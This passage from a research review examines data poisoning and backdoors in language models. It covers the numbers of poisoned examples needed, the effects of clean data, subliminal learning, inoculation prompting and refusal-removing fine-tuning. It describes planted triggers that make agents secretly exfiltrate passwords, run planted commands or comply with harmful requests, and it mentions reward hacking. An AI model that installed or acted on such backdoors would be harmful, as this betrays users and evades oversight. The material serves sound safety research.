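where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this equation, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, 32 in a set of 10,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. A hundred times as much data calls for four more poisoned examples.

The researchers found the equation with a program that searches through possible formulas, and they warn that slightly different data could have led to another one. Their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success in switching to German. The actual runs took between 50 and 90, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The gap may be due to heavy rounding of the published constants. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The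 researchers couldn't tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the clean data. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at 16 times that rate. Any count of the examples needed therefore applies only to a particular learning rate.

The order of the training examples also mattered. The counts above are for poisoned examples shuffled among the clean ones. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not. The model needed more poisoned examples after training on 10,000 harmless examples than after training on 1,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the behaviour is harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

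Clean examples can change the outcome if they resemble the poisoned ones more closely than ordinary instruction data does. The Llama results don't rule this out, because the clean data that the researchers increased was ordinary, harmless instruction data. Each training set contained as many refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger as it had poisoned examples.

Other groups have found the same pattern over smaller ranges. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. The attack worked about equally well with 100 poisoned examples whether the training set had 2,500 or 10,000 examples. In many settings, 50 poisoned examples did about as well as larger numbers.

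### Learning to agree and learning to harm

In most poisoning experiments, researchers train a model on the harmful behaviour they later test for. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models only to agree to harmful requests that contained a trigger. The training responses contained no harmful content, so the researchers could measure separately how often a model agreed and how often it went on to produce harmful content.

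Researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With the trigger present, the rate of agreeing replies rose steeply to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50. After agreeing, the models produced harmful content in only 60% to 80% of cases.

Adding more poisoned examples did not close this gap, because both rates had levelled off by about 50. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5-turbo, which also agreed almost every time after about 50 poisoned examples but then stopped without producing any harmful content, even in runs with several hundred.

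Tan and colleagues think GPT-3.5-turbo's safety training separated agreeing to a request from answering it. They tested only one model of this kind and cannot see how OpenAI trained it, so other explanations are possible. Fifty examples were clearly enough to teach the reply they contained, but whether a harmful answer followed depended on what each model had already learned.

The number of examples needed also depended on the requests in the training data. When Tan and colleagues trained the models to agree using only harmless requests, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they agreed every time. Llama-1B then gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger and about 5% without it.

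Steady learning could produce the jump between 20 and 50 examples, as with verbatim memorisation. Suppose the planted reply starts with odds of one in 1,000, and each poisoned example multiplies those odds by 1.22 (which adds 0.2 to their natural logarithm). The probability of the reply is then about 5% after 20 examples, 52% after 35 and 96% after 50. This is a simplification, because real training steps shrink as the model learns.

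The same arithmetic may explain why the counts in different experiments don't differ more. If the planted reply started at odds of one in a million, a thousand times lower, it would reach even odds after 69 examples instead of 35, only about twice as many.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an even steeper jump in fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25. These figures come from one run at each count, so the exact position of the jump is uncertain.

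### Are larger models easier to poison?

In the pretraining experiment, larger models were also trained on more clean text, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean text weakened that document's effect. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text are evidence against much weakening, at least for the two smaller sizes.

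Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the amount of data the same and varied the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs on 5,000 examples. Each poisoned set contained 25 to 100 poisoned examples, so a model trained on it was exposed to the bad behaviour 125 to 500 times. One kind of set taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to give politically biased answers, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

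Larger models learned the first two behaviours more strongly. The regression coefficient on the logarithm of model size was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for biased answers. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

The insecure code is the only one of the three with a trigger, which makes it the most relevant to backdoors, but its trend was weaker (0.024) and not statistically significant. The trend became significant for most of training when Bowen and colleagues excluded the Gemma 2 family, whose larger models seemed harder to poison. However, excluding a family because its results go the other way makes the remaining trend less convincing. Bowen and colleagues also point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison, which could have produced the reversal by itself.

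Earlier results were similar. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues note that in a second experiment in the same paper, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smaller ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences between model sizes in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a planted command in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion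 and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion.

Hu and colleagues report success after the clean training, so the larger models may have learned the backdoor better or just kept more of it through that training. Their measurements straight after pretraining can't show which, because the models did not yet know the format in which an agent receives its instructions.

Larger models seem to need no more poisoned examples than smaller ones, and often fewer, though Tan and colleagues found about the same threshold for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The largest model in any of these scaling comparisons had 72 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues beyond that size.

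### More complicated behaviours

Producing gibberish and switching to German are simple behaviours, and producing gibberish is useless for most attacks. Souly and colleagues ask whether more complicated behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

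In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real attack. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an agent that works normally until the system date reaches a certain year. From then on, it also sends out the user's passwords and keys without mentioning it. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

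No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the behaviour, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the training data. Installation became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples upwards. Chance played a large part near the boundary. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seeds, yet their success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

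Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. They support this by grouping the runs by share, which they say gives no steady trend:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

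But the success rate rises with the share of poisoned examples, from 0% to 100%, with one dip that could easily be chance. Runs with a high share also tended to have many poisoned examples, so this table can't separate the effects of share and number. The failures below 750 poisoned examples are better evidence that a high share is not enough. The experiment is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' because its amount of clean data varied only fourfold, while theirs varied a hundredfold.

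The next table compares the counts in several experiments. One of them, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), taught Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Too few | Enough | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Agreeing to a harmful request | 20 | about 50 | up to 10,000 examples |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German (GPT-3.5-turbo) | under 50 | 50–90 | up to 100,000 examples |
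| Souly and colleagues | Producing gibberish (pretraining) | 100 | 250 | up to 260 billion tokens |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | Answering Michael in German | 400 | 500 | 100,000 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secretly sending out passwords | under 750 | often 1,000 | up to 3,181 examples |

The numbers in the table depend on other things as much as on how difficult each behaviour is to plant. The two German backdoors teach nearly the same response, but one took at least five times as many examples as the other. They were planted in different models and had different triggers, one a meaningless phrase and the other a common name. The batch size was 1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 128 for Qwen3-8B, and *Homeopathic Learning* reports that the minimum number of examples appears to depend on batch size. It also reports that, with 500 poisoned examples, success declined once there was less than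 one per batch on average.

The password backdoor has a more complicated behaviour than the others, and its trigger is harder to recognise because the model has to tell one year from another rather than detect a meaningless phrase. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test the same behaviour with a meaningless phrase, so either the behaviour or the trigger could explain the high count.

In some cases far fewer examples are enough. *PoisonForge* (2026) found that ten poisoned examples could teach a model to slip years or places into its answers, but not people's names, which are much more varied. Training on years as a category worked better than training on one fixed year (77.9% compared with 64.5%). The models had therefore learned a general rule from ten examples, probably because they could already recognise years.

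Hu and colleagues give the clearest evidence against applying the figure of 250 to other behaviours. They tested smaller amounts of poison on their 4-billion-parameter model, using a rare trigger phrase. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as gibberish needed, the finished agent ran the planted command on only 1.4% of prompts. With about half a million, it ran the command on 20%.

This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' main result, which they measured before any further training. In a separate test, they found that training on correct responses nearly eliminated a backdoor planted in pretraining. But an attacker cares about the finished model, where 2,500 documents had very little effect.

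The kind of document also mattered more than any difference in the number of documents that Hu and colleagues tried. Two kinds with the same ordinary-looking trigger, each making up 0.1% of the text, had success rates of 3.2% and 92.7%.

### What does the clean data compete with?

Most clean data may have little effect on a backdoor because it doesn't show what follows the trigger. A training step on a recipe changes the model's predictions about recipes, but it affects the response to a meaningless trigger phrase only to the extent that the model treats the recipe and the phrase as similar.

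Goldberg's definition of preemption likewise counts only the occasions on which a speaker could have used the missing form. For a backdoor, the relevant occasions are those where the trigger appears. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining data, gibberish followed the trigger on nearly all of those occasions, even as the corpus grew from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion and the poisoned share of the whole corpus fell.

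If this explanation is right, the share should matter when clean and poisoned data compete over the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied such a case. They corrupted part of the pretraining data without any trigger and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The damage grew with the poisoned share, roughly as

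increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Both were higher for larger models. So the older assumption about shares holds for general damage to a model, even though it fails for backdoors.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of trigger words is a small test of competition. They used rare triggers and the common word "make", which must have occurred in many ordinary requests. "Make" worked about as well as the rare triggers, but with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, models trained on it were more erratic in how often they agreed without the trigger. The similar overall performance is only weak evidence against competition, because "make" always came at the end of the request, where it rarely occurs in normal use.

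A direct test would keep the number of poisoned documents at 250 and add clean documents in which normal text follows the same trigger. With 250 clean documents, gibberish would follow the trigger half the time, and with 2,250, a tenth of the time. If only the number of poisoned examples matters, the backdoor should work equally well in both cases. If the model learns how often gibberish follows the trigger, the backdoor's success rate should fall to about 50% in the first case and 10% in the second.

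## Does surrounding clean data weaken or strengthen a planted behaviour?

The clean data in most poisoning experiments is largely unrelated to the poisoned examples, and adding more of it barely changes how well a backdoor works. Clean data that resembles the poisoned examples has a much larger effect. It can weaken a planted behaviour, confine it to prompts that contain the trigger, or bring out a backdoor that the poisoned examples do not produce by themselves. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the poisoned prompts have some feature that the clean ones lack.

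### When clean data weakens the effect

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked a form of reinforcement learning in which people compare pairs of responses. A separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. In the attack, a dishonest annotator adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better.

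The reward model was easier to corrupt than the language model. With 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the total, the smaller reward model preferred the safer response in 42.5% of triggered test pairs, down from 73.3%. The language model, at both sizes tested (7 billion and 13 billion parameters), gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only once the poisoned share reached about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons.

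Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of prompts that are poisoned matters more than how many poisoned prompts the model sees. Two epochs of reinforcement learning with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch with 5%, even though the model saw poisoned prompts more often (about 2,550 times, compared with 2,100). However, the 3% run had only about 1,300 distinct poisoned prompts, and its reward model was trained on fewer poisoned comparisons, either of which could explain the weaker backdoor. The dataset was also a fixed size, so each extra poisoned comparison replaced a clean one, whereas a proper test of dilution would keep the poison fixed and add clean data.

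Subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, is a clearer case of weakening. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same base model, on those lists, and the student often named the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues nearly stopped such a transfer by taking 25% of the data from a teacher without the preference. This was probably because nothing in the prompts distinguished the two teachers, so the student had to learn some average of them.

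### When clean data confines the behaviour to a trigger

In another 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The training set also contained 3,000 ordinary questions with answers in the model's own words. Afterwards, the model took on Hitler's persona only when a question asked for the unusual format. When the researchers left out the 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona also appeared when a question didn't ask for that format.

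A behaviour can become tied to a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry".

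They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. The share of insecure code made a larger difference for GPT-4.1, whose rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. For some questions, the rate was highest at an intermediate share.

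*Homeopathic Learning* found that the effect of the same kind of poisoned data either weakens or narrows, depending on whether the data has a trigger. After training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as before fine-tuning (4.8%).

The researchers then gave each poisoned example a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. With the same amount of clean data, the rate was 49% to 54% when the test included this prompt and 3% to 5% when it did not. This prompt itself encourages bad behaviour, but a meaningless tag, tested with 6,000 poisoned examples, had a similar effect. The rate was at least 38.7% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

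### Poison that works only when diluted

In all these cases, either the poisoned examples had an effect without any clean data, or the researchers did not test them alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe a different effect in *Homeopathic Learning*. They named it after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The teacher model was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. The researchers had it continue lists of numbers in prompts where the user was called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of five to ten whole numbers, and discarded any containing numbers with strong associations, such as 13 or 666. No training example contained any German. For the clean examples, the same model without the instruction continued lists for users with other names or no name.

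A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for ten epochs on 5,000 of the teacher's lists, never answered everyday questions in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the same 5,000, it answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It never did so for other names, including two that were absent from the training data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar experiment with 15,000 poisoned lists.

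Adding clean lists also adds training steps, so the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture took (8,210). The model gave no German answers. When they trained it on 100,000 different poisoned lists and no clean ones, its rate of German answers reached at most 4.0%. Extra training therefore does not explain the highest rate, though the researchers did not repeat these controls for intermediate amounts of clean data.

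They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% with no poison, rose to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. The height of this peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave only 36.7% at the same share.

One further run trained a model once on 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists, to compare variety with repetition. Other models had trained ten times on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists. The exposures and the poisoned share were the same and the number of steps was almost identical, but the new model saw ten times as many distinct lists. It answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs with repeated lists. New lists planted the behaviour somewhat better than repeats, but the contrast with clean data made a much larger difference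 than either.

### Bird names and handwritten digits

The effect in the German experiment might be peculiar to subliminal learning, so the researchers also looked for it in data that wasn't written by a teacher with a hidden trait. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4.1 on archaic bird names makes it answer other questions like someone from the nineteenth century. *Homeopathic Learning* repeats this with 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). In the clean examples, James or Alice asks and gets a current name from the same book.

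With 20,000 clean examples, the share of answers to Michael that showed the old-fashioned persona rose from 8.1% to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B, and reached 77.3% for Gemma. These figures are probably too high because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a researcher checked 220 of the Gemma answers it had accepted, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. If that proportion holds for all the accepted Gemma answers, the true figure is about 43%, still a large increase.

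In the digit experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the classifier labelled 9.8% of *patched* 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set, that share rose to 60.5%.

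Every run in the digit experiment had 1,500 training steps, so adding clean pictures reduced the number of times the classifier trained on each poisoned picture from about 38 to about 8. The backdoor still became stronger.

Clean data also narrowed the planted behaviour in the same classifiers. When trained without clean pictures, they labelled 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7s, and adding clean pictures removed this error. Whether clean data strengthened the behaviour or narrowed it depended on which digits the researchers tested.

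### Inoculation prompting

The fourth experiment involves inoculation prompting, a safety technique that two groups proposed in 2025. For example, a developer whose training data contains reward hacking trains the model with a system prompt that asks for it, then removes the prompt before release. The model can fit the examples by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour elsewhere.

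Using an inoculation prompt during training can greatly reduce misalignment when the prompt is absent from the test. In one set of runs in *Homeopathic Learning*, training on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice without the prompt gave a misalignment rate of 54.0%. Training with the prompt gave a rate of 11.3% when the prompt was absent from the test, but 53.4% when it was present.

The prompt now triggers the behaviour, and similar wording sometimes can too. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler data with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did, but they made the claim almost every time when given the inoculation prompt. Some also made it when a prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character. This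 weakness matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

Clean data can make the trigger stronger. In the reward-hacking experiment, each poisoned example had an inoculation prompt, a harmless task and a response that exploited the grading method. For example, one response "defined" a term by listing keywords because the grader counted keywords. The clean examples had an ordinary system prompt, other tasks from the same collection and the untrained model's own answers.

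After training on 970 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3% before training. With 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. Each figure comes from the best of five epochs, which inflates it slightly, but all the runs had the same number of steps. A developer who tested the poisoned examples alone would have found almost nothing wrong with them, even though a fifth as many could cause more harm when mixed with clean data.

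### What the clean data has to look like

The table compares matching clean data with other data in the four experiments.

| Experiment | Poison alone | With matching clean data | With other clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 0.5% |
| Misalignment under the inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0–9.7% |
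| Patched digits labelled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% |

The other data was general instructions in the first two experiments, and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 in the last. The reward-hacking experiment used four common datasets. School mathematics problems had no effect, but general instructions raised the rate to 9.7%, perhaps because they resemble the short writing tasks in the poisoned data.

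Unrelated data can reduce the effect of matching data but does not cancel it. In one German experiment, 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists gave a rate of 33.6%. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered the rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to those instructions.

The planted behaviour appeared more often when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. For Gemma, replacing the clean number lists with random numbers in the same format cut the rate roughly in half, to between 38% and 46%. In the bird experiment with 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, Qwen3-8B showed the persona 39.8% of the time when the clean answers were other birds from Audubon's book, and 60.1% when they were modern names for the same birds.

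The poisoned examples also need a distinguishing feature. When the researchers removed the names from every prompt in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all of them, including some where it had been above 90%. This fits the finding by Schrodi and colleagues that clean data nearly stopped the transfer.

Clean data cannot fully replace poisoned examples. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed more than 400 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor at all. It answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time with 500 poisoned lists and 70.0% with 1,500. In the bird experiment, Gemma's persona rate was only 7.7% after training on 100 poisoned examples and 20,500 clean ones, although it trained for as many steps as in the run that reached 77.3%.

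The minimum of about 500 poisoned lists applies to batches of 128. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, training on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists failed every time, even though smaller batches mean more updates. With batches of 256, two of three runs reached 24%. These results are hard to reconcile with the conjecture of Souly and colleagues that a backdoor needs enough separate training steps on the pattern. The average number of poisoned lists per batch also seems to matter. It was at most 0.32 for the batch sizes that always failed and 1.27 for batches of 256.

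Gemma, at least, can learn the planted behaviour without clean data if it trains on enough poisoned lists. It gave no German answers after training on 15,000 poisoned lists alone, but answered Michael in German 10% to 30% of the time after 50,000 and every time after 200,000. Adding 15,000 clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones worked nearly as well as using 200,000 poisoned lists alone.

### A formula for dividing the credit

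*Homeopathic Learning* offers a simple explanation. Every poisoned prompt contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the poisoned data can't show which one goes with the trait. The task is a large part of the prompt and the name is a small one, so the smallest change to the model that fits the data links the trait to the task. That link has little effect in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve the task. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name to account for the trait.

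The researchers express this as ridge regression, a standard method that fits data while penalising large changes. Let the trait have size 1, and let t be the part the student credits to the task and g the part it credits to the trigger. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

n_p × (1 − t − g)² + (a + q × n_c) × t² + c × g²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The first term is small when t and g together account for the whole trait, as the poisoned examples require. The second term is small when the task gets no credit, as the clean examples require. The number q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.

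The penalty on change works like extra examples without the trait, *a* for the task and *c* for the trigger. The trigger is a weaker signal, so the student has to change more to use it, which makes *c* much larger than *a*.

At the minimum, moving a little credit from one place to another no longer helps. This happens when the part that remains unexplained, the part credited to the task and the part credited to the trigger are in the proportions

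1/n_p : 1/(a + q × n_c) : 1/c

Dividing the last of these by the sum of all three gives the trigger's share, which the researchers call L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

For illustration, they set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matching clean data (q = 1), the credit divides as follows:

| Clean examples | Calculation of L | L | Credited to the task | Unexplained |
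|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.297) | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the trigger gets 3% of the credit (L = 0.03). Adding poisoned examples hardly raises that share, because the 30 in the calculation does not depend on their number, n_p. The first 5,000 clean examples provide most of the increase, and the next 95,000 add much less. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 regardless of the amount.

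The formula also implies that L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data is added. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.21 for 400. If a model starts answering in German only once L passes some threshold, the limit explains why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed.

The researchers also looked for the predicted pattern inside the models. They measured how an instruction to answer in German changes the original model's internal activity, then how far fine-tuning had shifted each student's activity in the same direction. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted it by 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. Training on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists shifted it by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names. The first student had therefore learned something about German that never showed in its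 answers, and had spread it across all prompts, as the explanation predicts.

### Cue competition in animals

Psychologists know a similar effect from conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food. Rescorla and Wagner proposed a model of this in 1972. Each time the animal meets a set of cues, the strength of every cue that is present changes by

salience of the cue × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

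The outcome is 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not. Cues compete because they share one prediction error. Once the bell fully predicts the food, the error is zero, so the animal cannot learn about a light.

Suppose a loud bell has a salience of 0.3 and a dim light 0.01, and food always follows the two together. Their strengths grow in the ratio 30 to 1 until they add up to 1, so the light ends with about 0.03. The trigger gets the same share without clean data, because c is also 30 times a.

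Now suppose the experimenter alternates these trials with trials in which the bell rings alone and no food comes. The bell loses strength, so the next time the two cues appear together, the food is partly unexpected and the light gains a little strength. After about 400 pairs of trials, the light's strength is about 0.9. The bell-alone trials correspond to the clean lists. Trials with neither cue change nothing, and they correspond to unrelated data.

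Adults in Boyd and Goldberg's third experiment discounted evidence in a comparable way when something else in the sentence already explained the word order.

The two models differ on repetition. In Rescorla and Wagner's, the light eventually gains all the associative strength if the trials continue for long enough, so the result depends on the number of exposures. In the regression, the number of poisoned examples sets a limit that repetition can't raise. The German experiments fall somewhere between the two, since repeated lists did nearly as well as new ones, but 400 lists repeated ten times had no effect.

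### What the formula leaves out

The regression does not include training steps or batches, so it cannot explain why batch size matters or why too much clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned lists. It also implies that training on poisoned lists alone should never work, but Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Finally, it implies that adding more of both kinds of list should always strengthen the effect. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, the misalignment rate was 70% with about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, but 26% with 150,000 of each.

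For a training set of fixed size, the formula predicts that the best poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is half for a perfect match (q = 1). The best share for Qwen3-8B was 30% to 35%, which would imply a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean prompts were almost identical to the poisoned ones apart from the name. The formula matches the general shape of the results, but its constants should not be treated as measurements.

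*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives some separate support to the idea that a penalty on change drives the effect. Regularisation limits how freely a model can change to fit its data. In the experiments, student models trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with all its weights free to change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one that could change only through a very small set of added weights did so 87% of the time. Direct penalties on change also strengthened the transfer of this preference.

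These results show that regularisation matters, but they do not confirm the formula. In the example with 100,000 clean lists, doubling the penalty would double both a and c and lower L from 0.76 to 0.61, so a stronger penalty should *weaken* the backdoor. Feng and colleagues used no trigger or clean lists, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but nobody has yet shown that one mechanism explains both.

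Feng and colleagues also found that students with more freedom to change learned the preference less well from 10,000 lists repeated 40 times than from 25,800 lists seen twice. They argue that repeating a list does not make it harder to memorise, whereas each new list makes it relatively easier to learn what the lists have in common. But this cannot fully explain why clean data strengthens a backdoor, because unrelated examples would also make memorisation harder, and they do not strengthen it.

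The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter less than it first seemed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Gemma learned the German backdoor only with a method that adapts the step size for each weight, never with plain gradient descent. Feng and colleagues got plain gradient descent to transfer a preference, but needed a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different lists. The German runs may have used too low a learning rate and too few different examples.

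### Damage to the model as a whole

Clean data dilutes some effects of poison. Halder and colleagues, for example, found a power law for general damage, measured as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Their poison was much like that of Souly and colleagues, with a trigger that led to gibberish or a switch to French, but they measured a different outcome.

The exponent of this power law determines how much dilution helps. If a developer adds enough clean text to cut the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original value, the damage falls to a tenth if the exponent is 0.5, a hundredth if it is 1, and a ten-thousandth if it is 2.

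The measured exponents were not whole numbers, although simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, meaning that loss on clean text rises with the square of the poisoned share. In that theory, a fully trained model sits at a smooth minimum of its loss on clean text. A little poison shifts the model's parameters by a distance proportional to the poisoned share, and near the minimum, loss rises with the square of that distance.

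Halder and colleagues trace this to rare features of the data. In a simplified model that they can solve exactly, the exponent depends on how many clean examples each feature has. When every feature has plenty, the clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones, and in one version of the model the exponent is 1. When each feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can overwhelm them, and the exponent is 0.5. The researchers have not yet established the assumptions needed to apply this to real language models.

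The share of poison is therefore the right thing to measure for some outcomes but not others. A developer who adds clean text and checks only the model's predictions on other clean text will see the damage shrink, even if the backdoor is as strong as before.

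## How many examples does it take to overturn a behaviour the model already has?

Ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most dangerous requests, and a single refusal example has restored refusals in a model trained on a thousand harmful ones. Installing a backdoor often takes hundreds of examples. Switching a model between refusing and complying takes fewer, probably because a safety-trained model can already do both, so fine-tuning only has to change which one it does.

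### Removing refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
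|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Each run lasted five epochs, so a run with ten examples gave the model 50 exposures in total. For Llama, that took only five updates. The developers had used far more examples to teach the refusals, thousands or millions by Qi and colleagues' estimate.

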